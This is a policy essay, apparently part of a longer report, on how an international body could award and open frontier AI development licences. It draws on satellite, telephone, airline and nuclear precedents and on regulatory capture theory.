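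The need for speed and secrecy justifies an emergency power to suspend a licence. It is a much weaker reason to award licences in secret, because an applicant for a first-tier licence does not yet have a near-frontier model, so nobody is in danger while officials write down their reasons. A national regulator that awarded licences in private could reward or punish a company without anyone else being able to tell. A separate international agency should therefore award the licences, while national regulators help with inspections and carry out urgent suspensions.

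### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the US set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry funds FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would pay most of the new body's costs, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

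Developers would show the body their frontier models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. The body might revise its tests every quarter and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. Any organisation could become a recognised "Frontier Lab" by building a model that reached set scores on the body's benchmarks. After a monopoly, newcomers could not qualify this way, because the general ban would stop them from building such a model.

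Industry money would help the body pay for scarce experts and large-scale tests, but it could make the body less independent. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this problem by requiring more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can have conflicts of interest too. The article recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, though their money could pay for shared testing equipment. It also predicts that American allies would be reluctant to let a body funded by American companies set international standards. China would presumably be even more reluctant.

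An official version of the plan would probably have come under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator and supervise it (Fortune, 2026). That version stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the administration, as Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

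The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. Unlike FINRA, it would also have no public agency above it that could correct it when it favours its members.

The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected that the wrong people might write them. Cohere competes with these laboratories and so has its own interest in the rules, but the objection has merit. If the authority admitted only developers that had run a frontier model for three years without a serious incident, the rule would seem reasonable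 on safety grounds, but after a monopoly only the project and perhaps its contractors could satisfy it.

An industry body would be even less independent at the end of an exclusive phase than it is now. The only companies with recent frontier experience would be the project's contractors, and most of the others interested in joining the body would be applicants writing the rules for their own admission. Companies should be able to comment on draft rules and help build the tests, but they should not vote on the rules or on each other's applications.

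### Outside auditors and the White House accord

A small international agency would need outside auditors to do some of the checking, and American companies have already promised to hire them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

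The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. But Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had reported anything.

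If these audits continue, they could give a future licensing body evidence about how companies behaved before the monopoly. They will be less useful if each company picks its own auditor, because an auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. For a licence, the agency should assign the auditor, pay it from a common fund, and receive the full report at the same time as the applicant's board. The agency could also have a second auditor repeat part of the work without seeing the first auditor's results.

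### Standards, scores, auctions and lotteries

The simplest way to award licences is to give one to everyone who meets a published standard. Applicants know what they have to do, and a refused applicant can challenge a specific finding. But if eight developers pass and there are only three places, the agency needs a further rule for choosing among them. Otherwise, it might raise the standard until only three pass, and so choose the winners without admitting it.

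Under comparative scoring, the licensing body ranks the applicants and licenses those at the top. For example, an applicant's security and its safety record could each count for 40 per cent of the score, and its governance for 20 per cent.

| Applicant | Security | Safety record | Governance | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 |

A's total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, and B's is 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4. A wins, although its security is so poor that someone could probably steal the model. If the agency requires at least 5 on every criterion, A is ineligible and B gets the licence.

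Giving security more weight is a less reliable solution. If its weight is *w* and the other two criteria share the rest in the same proportions as before, A scores 10 − 8*w* and B scores 6 + *w*. B wins once *w* is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent, so an increase of less than five percentage points changes the winner. Applicants would have good reason to argue over the weights. Even if security counted for 60 per cent, A would score 5.2 and beat an applicant that scored 5 on all three criteria.

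Errors in scoring can still let an applicant pass a minimum it should fail. Suppose the minimum for security is 5, ten applicants all deserve a 4, and a panel's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. Each applicant has a 16 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 82 per cent. If the agency averages the scores of four independent panels, the chance that at least one passes falls to 21 per cent. Using several panels is expensive, but the agency would have a few dozen applicants at most.

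An auction would raise money, some of which could go to countries waiting for a licence. Losing bidders would also find the result hard to dispute. But an auction tends to favour less cautious developers. Suppose two qualified developers each expect to earn $5 billion from a licence before paying for safety. One plans to spend $2 billion on safety and the other only the required $1 billion. The careful developer can bid up to $3 billion, and its competitor wins by bidding slightly more. A developer that hoped to keep later entrants out could bid even higher, since it would expect larger profits. State laboratories would distort the auction further because they could bid with public money.

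A lottery among the developers that pass would remove any reason to lobby over the final choice. It would also make it harder for the winners to claim later that they deserve special treatment. With eight qualified developers and three places, each would have a 37.5 per cent chance. If the losers still qualify in the next round, and that round has three more places and no new applicants, each would have a 60 per cent chance. A developer that qualified at the start would therefore have a one-in-four chance of still waiting after two rounds.

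A lottery gives the most secure applicant no better chance than one that barely passed vetting. Companies might also enter several subsidiaries. A company with one entry among six has a 50 per cent chance of winning one of three licences. If it also enters two subsidiaries, making eight entries, its chance of winning at least one licence rises to 82 per cent. The agency should therefore accept only one application from each group of companies under common control.

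The best method is to set a demanding minimum on each criterion, then hold a lottery if more developers qualify than there are places. The proposal above reserves one place for an American developer and one for a Chinese developer, so the agency would hold a separate draw for each. A multinational laboratory might be the only candidate for the third place, in which case it would only need to meet the minimums. Developers that exceeded the minimums could still benefit, because the agency could raise their ceilings sooner after they started work.

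### Criteria, reasons, deadlines, recusal and appeal

Applicants need to see the criteria and pass marks, though not the individual test questions, years before they apply. Less is public under the June order, because officials set the threshold for a covered model through a classified process. A developer can ask whether its model is above the threshold but may not be able to plan for the answer.

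The agency should give every applicant written reasons, with a finding on each criterion and the evidence for it. The public version could omit details that would help attackers, as long as vetted staff at the applicant could read them. Anthropic complained that the letter it received in June gave no specific details of the government's concern, so the company had to infer what to fix. The agency should also publish its reasons for accepting an applicant, because other states will want to know whether the applicant met the standard.

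Both the agency and the applicant should have to meet deadlines. The agency might have 60 days to review the documents and 30 days to decide after the inspections and trial period. If it missed a deadline, the applicant should be able to ask an appeal panel to set a new one. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because an understaffed agency could then end up licensing an insecure developer.

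Officials should withdraw from a decision if they have recently worked for the applicant or one of its competitors, or own shares in either. A government should not vote on its own developer or on a competitor for the same place. Suppliers also have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia, which signed the accord, would gain from every extra licensee that bought its AI chips. Strict recusal could leave the agency short of experts, since so few people understand frontier training, but it could still question people with conflicts of interest as witnesses without giving them a vote. Assessors should also have to wait perhaps two years before taking a job with a licensee.

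An appeal panel of judges and technical experts, none of them employed by the agency or the project, could check whether the agency had followed its rules and whether the evidence supported its findings. If either check failed, the panel would send the application to new assessors instead of granting the licence itself. If the place had already gone to another developer, a successful appellant could have the first place in the next round. A refusal should remain in force during the appeal, because a mistaken refusal delays the applicant by some months, while a mistaken licence could lead to the theft of a model, which nobody could recover. Suspensions should also remain in force, but the panel should review them within days, since customers may depend on the service. Anthropic's customer could take the Commerce Department to court, but international organisations usually have immunity from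 national courts, so without an appeal panel a rejected applicant might have no way to challenge the decision.

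## How the first entrants behaved when other monopolies were opened

Even if the first three or four licences were awarded fairly, their holders would have a reason to oppose issuing more, because each new licence would reduce the value of theirs. Governments faced this conflict when they opened satellite communications, British telephone networks, American air routes and nuclear power in stages.

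### International satellites

Intelsat, the model for the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, started in 1964 under American control. According to Forethought, the United States had about 60 per cent of the votes, Comsat, a private American company, managed the system, and the rules did not allow separate regional systems. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and created a procedure for members that wanted their own satellites.

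The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) required, in Article XIV(d), that a member planning a separate system for international telephone and television traffic give Intelsat all relevant information about it and consult the Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote. One aim was to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to reach its findings, which needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so if 100 states voted, 34 could block any finding, favourable or unfavourable. The findings were recommendations, and the agreement did not expressly forbid a member to go ahead after an unfavourable one.

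The information and the advice on it passed through Intelsat's Board of Governors, which represented the signatories, the organisations that sold Intelsat's services in each country. A newcomer therefore had to show its plans to the businesses it hoped to compete with. According to the trial court in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp* (1996), the signatories ranged from government ministries to private corporations, and many were national post and telephone companies.

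In 1983 several private ventures applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC, for permission to launch rival satellite systems. Goodale describes in *The New Cable-TV Act* how the Reagan administration kept the applications on hold while it decided on a policy. On 28 November 1984 the president determined in his *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* that the national interest required separate systems. In July 1985 the FCC conditionally approved three applicants and gave two others 30 days to correct their proposals.

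The new companies could not connect their satellites to the public telephone network. They could sell or lease capacity to customers such as broadcasters and large firms, but ordinary telephone calls stayed with Intelsat. The Federal Register (1996) says the restriction was meant to protect Intelsat's core revenue. The US also had to consult Intelsat about each system under Article XIV(d). Intelsat had cleared other systems case by case, but the FCC found that it had never developed a numerical test of economic harm, so an applicant could not work out in advance how much business it would be allowed to take from Intelsat.

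Each new system also needed approval from at least one foreign authority. In many countries, a newcomer could reach local customers only through the telephone monopoly, which owned part of Intelsat. In 1988 PanAmSat, the most important newcomer, launched its first satellite, which eventually served more than 70 countries. Yet Hahn and Kroszner's *Lost in Space* still described Intelsat's position in 1990 as a virtual monopoly.

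PanAmSat sued Comsat under American antitrust law. Its evidence included a "boycott resolution" against separate systems, which members had adopted and reaffirmed at Intelsat meetings. The trial judge ruled in 1996 that Comsat's activities related to the resolution were immune from discovery and could not count as evidence, according to the Second Circuit, a US appeals court. The judge found for Comsat on what remained. Intelsat had privileges and immunities in 45 member countries, which, according to the OECD, included immunity from competition law. The early holders could therefore discuss their future competitors at official meetings with little fear of the courts.

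The US government removed the limits on traffic in stages. In 1991 the Bush administration let private systems connect their corporate customers' lines to the public network and promised full competition by 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The FCC then eased its rules and set the remaining limits to expire in January 1997. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* supported that order but objected that the FCC had not first asked for public comment. Under this schedule, the newcomers would wait 12 years after Reagan's decision to choose their customers freely.

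By then Intelsat was losing its advantages. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, testified in 1997 that companies would launch 76 commercial satellites that year, and that the threat from new satellite systems and undersea cables had led Intelsat and similar organisations to consider restructuring. According to Forethought, competition lowered prices in rich countries, and rules against price discrimination forced Intelsat to charge poor countries the same low prices. With the Cold War over, the US had less reason to support Intelsat. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's American business unless it privatised, which it did in 2001. The signatories received shares in the new company, which bought PanAmSat in 2006.

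### British telephones

In 1981 Parliament allowed the government to license competitors to British Telecom (BT), which was still state-owned. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) describes what followed. In June 1981 a consortium of Cable & Wireless, British Petroleum and a bank applied to build a network called Mercury. Mercury's 25-year licence of February 1982 required it to connect 30 cities by fibre-optic cable and limited its telephone business to 3 per cent of BT's. The limit was meant to protect BT's investment plans.

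The government soon changed its mind about the limit. In December 1983 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no plans to limit any operator's revenue and that Mercury would get a new licence (Hansard, 1983). Without the limit, Mercury would have to invest much more, and in return it asked for protection from other newcomers. In November 1983 the government had promised not to license another national fixed-line telephone operator for seven years.

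No other company had applied in 1981, so at first the promise did not exclude any actual applicant. The OECD's *Regulatory Reform in the Telecommunications Industry* (2002) explains that the promise was made because several newcomers might have taken customers from each other instead of from BT, while a single one could grow faster. The promise also gave BT time to adapt and protected Mercury's shareholders in what looked like a very risky business.

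Mercury could make little use of the first two years. It gained the right to dig up streets only in December 1984, and the regulator, Oftel, did not order BT to connect Mercury's switched calls until October 1985. Mercury began offering basic services in 1986, after more than two of the seven years had passed.

Estimates of Mercury's share around the end of the seven-year duopoly differ because they measure different things. BT had lost only 4 per cent of its market by 1991, according to *United Kingdom*, a country study from the Swiss regulator BAKOM. Spiller and Vogelsang give Mercury 6 per cent of the whole telecoms market by 1992. Oftel figures reported by Tech Monitor, a trade publication, put Mercury at 10 per cent of retail call revenue in 1993–94 and BT at 88 per cent. On each of these measures, BT kept roughly nine-tenths of the business or more.

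The OECD reports criticism that the duopoly policy shielded BT from full competition and gave Mercury a false sense of security, so that Mercury expanded cautiously and concentrated on the most profitable customers. Spiller and Vogelsang view the policy more favorably. They credit it with encouraging Mercury's investment, and note that 96 of the 100 largest British companies were using Mercury's network by 1992. Mercury made its first profit, £17.7 million, in 1989 and earned £155 million in 1992. The policy created a viable second company but did little for households during its seven years.

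Hansard (1990) records that the trade minister, Peter Lilley, opened the promised review in November 1990 with a proposal to end the duopoly. Mercury had argued that seven years of experience made it uniquely able to challenge BT and that further licences would weaken competition. Tech Monitor reported that when this argument failed to persuade the government, Mercury began to describe itself as an ordinary operator that did not need the restrictions imposed on BT. But it still opposed new competitors in international calls, a lucrative business in which it had 15 per cent of the market. BT was more hostile and publicly attacked the government's whole competition policy.

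The government mostly overruled them both. In March 1991 Lilley announced that it would grant licences "unless there are specific reasons to the contrary" (Hansard, 1991). When the opposition accused him of rushing, he answered that companies had had seven years' notice and that some 200 had submitted proposals. By July the government had received five formal applications and more than 20 strong expressions of interest, according to a later entry in Hansard (1991). A year after that, the totals were 36 applications and ten licences, by Spiller and Vogelsang's count.

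International calls were the exception. Other companies could rent lines from BT or Mercury and resell them on some routes, but only those two could run international networks until the end of 1996. The government then licensed 44 more companies at once. Mercury's protection had lasted 13 years instead of seven in the part of the market it had fought hardest to keep. Spiller and Vogelsang also note that both companies' share prices rose relative to the market after the review, which suggests that investors had feared worse.

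The review also protected a new group, the cable television companies. They planned to invest more than £3 billion in networks that could carry telephone calls, and Lilley worried that they would hold back if BT could sell television nationally. He therefore kept BT and Mercury out of national broadcasting for at least ten years. This helped the cable companies as the duopoly had helped Mercury, and gave them the same reason to ask for longer protection.

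Opening the mobile telephone market went better. In 1985 the government let two companies open networks, Vodafone and a joint venture partly owned by BT, and it licensed more around 1990. The OECD knows of no serious criticism of this duopoly. Vodafone soon overtook BT's venture, and one of the later entrants eventually had more customers than Vodafone, so an early licence alone did not decide who led the market 15 years later. Both of the first mobile companies had to build a network and find customers from nothing, whereas Mercury needed connections to a company that already served almost everyone.

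### American airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave permanent certificates to the airlines already flying. Sixteen of them became the "trunk" carriers, which served the main routes between large cities. Any other company that wanted to fly between states had to persuade a federal agency, soon named the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), that it was "fit, willing, and able" and that "public convenience and necessity" required the service. The law set no date for revisiting the arrangement.

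Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to enter the scheduled domestic airline business. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy found in 1975 that the CAB had granted none of these applications. The board did let "local service" airlines connect small towns to the trunk network from the 1940s, at first on temporary certificates. Congress made those certificates permanent in 1955, so these airlines also turned a trial into a lasting right. Charter companies received a lesser status, and a 1961 House hearing, *Limited Air Carrier Certificates*, considered limited certificates for them. But no newcomer became a trunk carrier, and mergers had reduced the original 16 to about ten by the late 1970s.

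The existing airlines could take part in hearings on new routes and appeal the decisions. *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*, a history by the enthusiasts' society WAHS, describes cases that dragged on for months or years while carriers tried to limit competition on their most profitable routes. The CAB also gave longer routes to weaker airlines to keep them solvent, and a board that felt responsible for every existing carrier's finances could find a reason to refuse almost any new one.

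The size of the market did not justify the CAB's refusal to admit new trunk carriers. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, puts the airlines' growth at 12.7 per cent a year from 1946 to 1974, a roughly 28-fold increase. He concludes that regulation let them charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than they could have without it. Safety does not explain the refusals either. The CAB lost control of safety rules in 1958, according to *The Regulated Era 1938-1978* on the enthusiasts' site Yesterday's Airlines, but it kept refusing new trunk carriers for another two decades.

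Economists could estimate how regulation affected fares because the CAB did not regulate every airline. Its powers covered only flights between states, so Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas needed only state permission, and both charged much less than the CAB-regulated carriers. Established airlines could also delay a newcomer. Southwest got its Texas certificate in 1968, but Braniff, Continental and another established airline went to court, and Southwest could not start flying until 1971. A federal grand jury later indicted two of the three for conspiring against it.

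Passengers had little influence on the board for most of this time. When the CAB moved to abolish youth discounts, letters and petitions from young travellers hardly affected its decisions. Fares rose in the 1970s with inflation and the price of fuel, and deregulation then gained powerful supporters. Kennedy held hearings, Presidents Ford and Carter backed reform, and in 1977 Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board. Kahn began to approve new services before Congress changed the law. Most of the trunk airlines opposed deregulation, although the largest, United, came to support it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the CAB closed at the end of 1984.

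### American nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for the situation after an exclusive phase, because a government opened a dangerous technology that it had developed itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The law did not limit the number of licensees, but few companies could afford a reactor, and those that had worked on government contracts started with an advantage.

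Some members of Congress feared that a handful of companies would take over an industry that taxpayers had paid to create. Section 105c of the Act therefore required an antitrust review before the AEC issued a commercial licence. The attorney general advised the commission, which decided whether the licensed activities would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If so, the commission could refuse the licence or attach conditions.

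For 16 years the review had no effect on power stations. The AEC could issue commercial licences only after finding that a type of reactor had "practical value", and it never made this finding. Instead it gave every power reactor, including large plants that utilities built to sell electricity, a research and development licence, which section 105c did not cover. When towns in North Carolina objected to the licences for one of these plants, a federal appeals court sided with the AEC in 1969. The next year Congress abolished the requirement for a finding and extended the review to all new commercial power reactors.

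Most of the complainants were municipal utilities and rural cooperatives that bought power from a large neighbouring utility and were too small to finance a plant. Few were companies that wanted to build their own reactors. The large utility often owned the only transmission lines in the area and could refuse to sell the smaller ones a share of its reactor or to carry electricity they had bought elsewhere. With advice from the Justice Department, the AEC and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attached conditions to many licences that required owners to sell shares and carry the electricity. In the best-known dispute, the NRC required Alabama Power to offer a local cooperative part of its Farley plant, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1982.

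These conditions gave small utilities access to nuclear power and transmission lines without adding reactors. The NRC also kept them in force after circumstances changed. It refused when several Ohio utilities asked to drop theirs on the grounds that power from their reactors had turned out to be expensive, so owning one no longer gave them an advantage.

By then there was little need for the antitrust review. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and for almost 30 years nobody applied to build a new one. In 1996 federal energy regulators required utilities across the country to open their transmission lines to others. That rule gave small utilities much of what they had previously won through reviews of individual plants. The NRC argued that it was duplicating the work of antitrust and energy agencies. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ended the antitrust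 review for new applications but left existing license conditions in force.

### End dates, votes and patrons

The four cases differ on three points that the members of an AI agreement could settle in advance.

| Industry | How long the privilege lasted | End date | Who decided on entry | Outsiders' patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 12 years after the US admitted rivals | None until 1991, then 1997 | National governments, after consulting Intelsat | The US president |
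| British telephones | 7 years, or 13 for international networks | A review after 7 years | The trade minister | Ministers and the regulator |
| US airlines | 40 years | None | The CAB | None until the 1970s |
| US nuclear power | 16 years without antitrust review | None | The AEC, then the NRC | The Justice Department, mainly after 1970 |

The British duopoly was the shortest privilege and the only one with a review date set from the start. The date guaranteed only a review, but it meant that Mercury had to argue publicly for an extension. American airlines never had to do so, because a newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service. But Lilley belonged to a government that wanted competition, and a minister with other views could have renewed the duopoly at the same review. We therefore cannot use these four cases to separate the effect of the date from the effect of the government's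 preferences.

The early holders in all four industries delayed newcomers without having a binding vote on who came next. Intelsat's members could only make recommendations, and the American airlines had no seat on the CAB. The early holders instead used hearings, lawsuits and their control of the connections that newcomers needed. Taking away the first AI licensees' vote is therefore necessary but would not protect later applicants by itself.

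A strong patron was the most consistent factor in whether applicants got in. PanAmSat had the US government behind it, while the 79 rejected airline applicants had no comparably powerful supporter until Kennedy held his hearings. But patrons also have their own interests. Goodale puts Comsat's share of the votes on Intelsat's board at 24 per cent in the mid-1980s. Votes and ownership were both based on use of the system, so Comsat would have borne only about a quarter of any profits Intelsat lost to an American competitor. The US government had much less reason to help a foreign competitor.

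The early holders also kept the most valuable business longest. Intelsat kept ordinary telephone calls to itself for 12 years after the US decided to admit rivals, and BT and Mercury kept international networks to themselves for almost six years after their duopoly officially ended. In both cases, the government could announce an opening and still leave the early holders with much of their income. The equivalent for AI would be to let later licensees train models but not sell them to large customers, or to give those licensees a lower ceiling than the first group.

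### Where AI differs

An extra telephone company could at worst waste its investors' money and take some of BT's, but an extra AI developer could lose control of a model that harms people everywhere. The first AI licensees would therefore have a better argument against newcomers than Mercury or the airlines had, and outsiders would find it harder to tell when the argument was an excuse. The US government could make different agencies responsible for aviation safety and market entry, but an AI licence cannot separate the two as neatly because every new site adds some risk of theft.

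If Britain had licensed too many telephone companies, some would have gone bankrupt and competitors would have bought their cables. Nobody could undo a theft of model weights that way, which is a reason to open AI development more slowly than Britain opened its telephone market after 1991.

But AI changes so fast that a delay of the same length would matter much more. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall about 2,200-fold over the seven years of the British duopoly. At Ho's tenfold rate, it would fall ten-million-fold. A first review after seven years would come far too late to correct a mistake in the first round, and a 12-year wait like the satellite companies faced might amount to permanent exclusion.

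New entrants in the older industries often started outside the protected market. Cable companies built their networks to sell television, undersea fibre took calls from Intelsat, and Southwest grew within Texas until Congress opened interstate routes. Such businesses also gave governments a comparison. Flights within California, for example, cost less than regulated flights of the same length. During an exclusive phase, the general ban on AI development would deliberately prevent companies from starting this way, so nobody could measure what the public was losing by waiting.

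Excluded AI developers would also differ in how much their governments could help them. All the outsiders in these four cases, even PanAmSat, could appeal to a government that had the power to change the rules. An American or Chinese developer left out of the first round could do the same, and a European one might be able to. An Indian or Kenyan developer would depend on a government with few votes and few chips.

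## How licensees could block further opening, and the terms that hinder them

The first AI licensees would have the same reason to delay competitors as the telephone companies, airlines and satellite operators had. Three economists developed most of the theory of how this happens. George Stigler explained why firms seek regulation, Mancur Olson explained why small groups win political fights against large ones, and Gordon Tullock explained why a privilege survives after it stops making its holders rich.

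### Why four licensees would resist a fifth

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. Only the state can coerce people, and a firm can try to have that power used against its competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that firms prefer barriers to entry over subsidies because newcomers usually get a share of a subsidy. In return for regulation, politicians receive campaign money, help in getting out the vote, and jobs for party members. AI licensees would not have to ask for a barrier, only to keep the one that the general ban had already created.

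Suppose each of four licensees earns $10 billion a year more than a normal return on its capital, and that opening the field would compete all of this away. A year's delay would then be worth $40 billion to the four, or about $110 million a day, and extending a public consultation by 90 days would be worth almost $10 billion. The assumed profit is high by the standards of 2026 but not absurd. According to R&D World, Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million in the second quarter, on revenue of $10.9 billion. The assumed profit is between four and five times that rate, but a licensee would have far fewer competitors.

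The $40 billion would come from customers. If all eight billion people bore an equal share, each would lose $5 a year, and hardly anyone would campaign over that. Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, adds that people in a large group benefit from a campaign whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others. Small groups organise more easily. Lecture slides from UC San Diego describe an extreme case, the "privileged group", in which one member gains so much that it will pay for the whole effort. A licensee that could buy a year's delay for $500 million would get back twenty times what it spent, even if the other three contributed nothing.

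Developers waiting for a licence are also few and rich, but they have little reason to push for a general opening, which would compete away the extra profit that attracts them. Each would do better to get one of a few new licences and then help keep everyone else out, much as Mercury did in Britain. Large customers have more reason to push for opening. If the 100 biggest buyers of AI paid half of the $40 billion, it would save them an average of $200 million each a year, though some might hesitate to offend a supplier they depended on.

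*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) describes a trap that appears once the first owners sell. If investors expect the extra $10 billion a year to last forever and want a 10 per cent return, they will pay $100 billion for it. The sellers keep the windfall and the buyers earn only an ordinary 10 per cent, yet opening the field would then cost the buyers $100 billion. They might include pension funds and employees who took part of their pay in shares. American trucking permits became valuable in this way. In 1976 Associated Transport sold permits for $20.6 million that it had carried in its accounts at $976,000.

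Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, finds the same problem in New York's taxi licences. Ending the limit on licences would wipe out drivers' savings, and phasing it out might not help, because few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. Dublin gave established operators new licences to sell to newcomers, which Kay thinks eased the problem without removing it. Doing the same for AI would let the first licensees choose their competitors. If the members wanted to compensate licensees at all, the licensing body should choose the newcomers and pay the licensees from the fees.

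How much investors would lose from an opening on schedule depends on how long they expect the privilege to last. They will pay about $17 billion for it if they are sure it will end after two years, but about $59 billion if they see an even chance that it will become permanent. In the second case, they will still be counting on $50 billion when the two years are up, and opening on schedule would destroy that value. The members should therefore announce the end date before any licensee sells shares, and require licensees to repeat it in every prospectus.

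The theory has limits. Stigler's statistical tests covered only truck weights and occupational licences, and he called the licence results "not robust". A few years later, the US deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators. ProMarket (2021) concludes that the theory explains the beginning and end of regulation poorly, and what happens in between rather better. The economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory so that regulators balance the demands of consumers and industry. Under his version, licensees could lose if enough other people cared.

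Peltzman also accepts that a rule can both protect the public and favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites drug trials, which large companies can afford more easily, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which led many small banks to close. AI licensees would probably block further opening mainly through rules of this kind, which would make the blocking hard to spot.

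### Four ways to keep applicants waiting

Licensees could first ask for higher standards. If a new rule cost each of the four $1 billion a year and kept everyone else out, they would pay $4 billion to protect $40 billion, a gain even if the rule did nothing for safety. The rule could exclude newcomers without mentioning them, for example by requiring data that only a developer with a near-frontier model could supply. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) thought large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

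Licensees could also control the evidence. They and the project would run nearly all the experiments on near-frontier models, and decide which failures to study and which results to publish. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. An applicant could not refute a claim about near-frontier models without access to one. The licensing body should therefore give independent researchers access to the licensees' models from the first day, and let them publish results the licensees dislike.

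People who move between the licensees and the licensing body are a subtler problem. An assessor who hopes to work for a licensee may hesitate to annoy it. One who used to work there may sincerely believe that its methods are the only safe ones, and so mark down an applicant for using others. The first tier would then lose some of the variety in research that justified it. One of Wei and colleagues' experts compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible specialists were independent of the industry.

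Finally, sponsoring states could vote in their own companies' interests. A government that taxed the extra profit at 20 per cent would collect $2 billion a year from each licensee, and would also gain jobs and early use of the models. Under Forethought's voting shares, the United States could defeat any proposal that needed a simple majority. Governments that distrust each other might still cooperate to keep out new licensees. An American and a Chinese licensee would compete for customers, but both their governments would gain by excluding a European one.

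Licensees might also find allies in industries that fear AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of capture not only by AI companies but also by schools and universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and the media, whose interests AI threatens. A professional association that wanted less competition from machines could support the licensees' objections without being paid to.

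### What AI companies have done so far

No AI company holds an exclusive licence, so the evidence from current policy is indirect. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American policy experts, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They define capture as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying alone does not count. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about the companies' influence.

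The experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, more often than any other channel (15 of the 17 interviews). They also mentioned direct advocacy (13), influence through academic research (10), control of information (9), the high status of technology executives and engineers (7), and influence on the media (7). Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three raised the use of regulation against competitors, and two of them played it down. One thought companies had too little commercial success to protect, and the other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

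A more recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), also finds companies mostly resisting rules. It identifies 27 mechanisms of capture and 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter rules. The counts describe what journalists reported and do not measure how much capture there is.

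Both studies describe companies in a fairly open market, where most rules are a burden. A licensee would still want light rules for itself, but it would also gain from heavy rules for applicants. It could ask for both, for instance by supporting a strict entry test that did not apply to renewals. The experts' lack of concern about competition in 2024 is therefore not very reassuring. At least one of the companies has also since gained the large revenues that the experts thought were missing.

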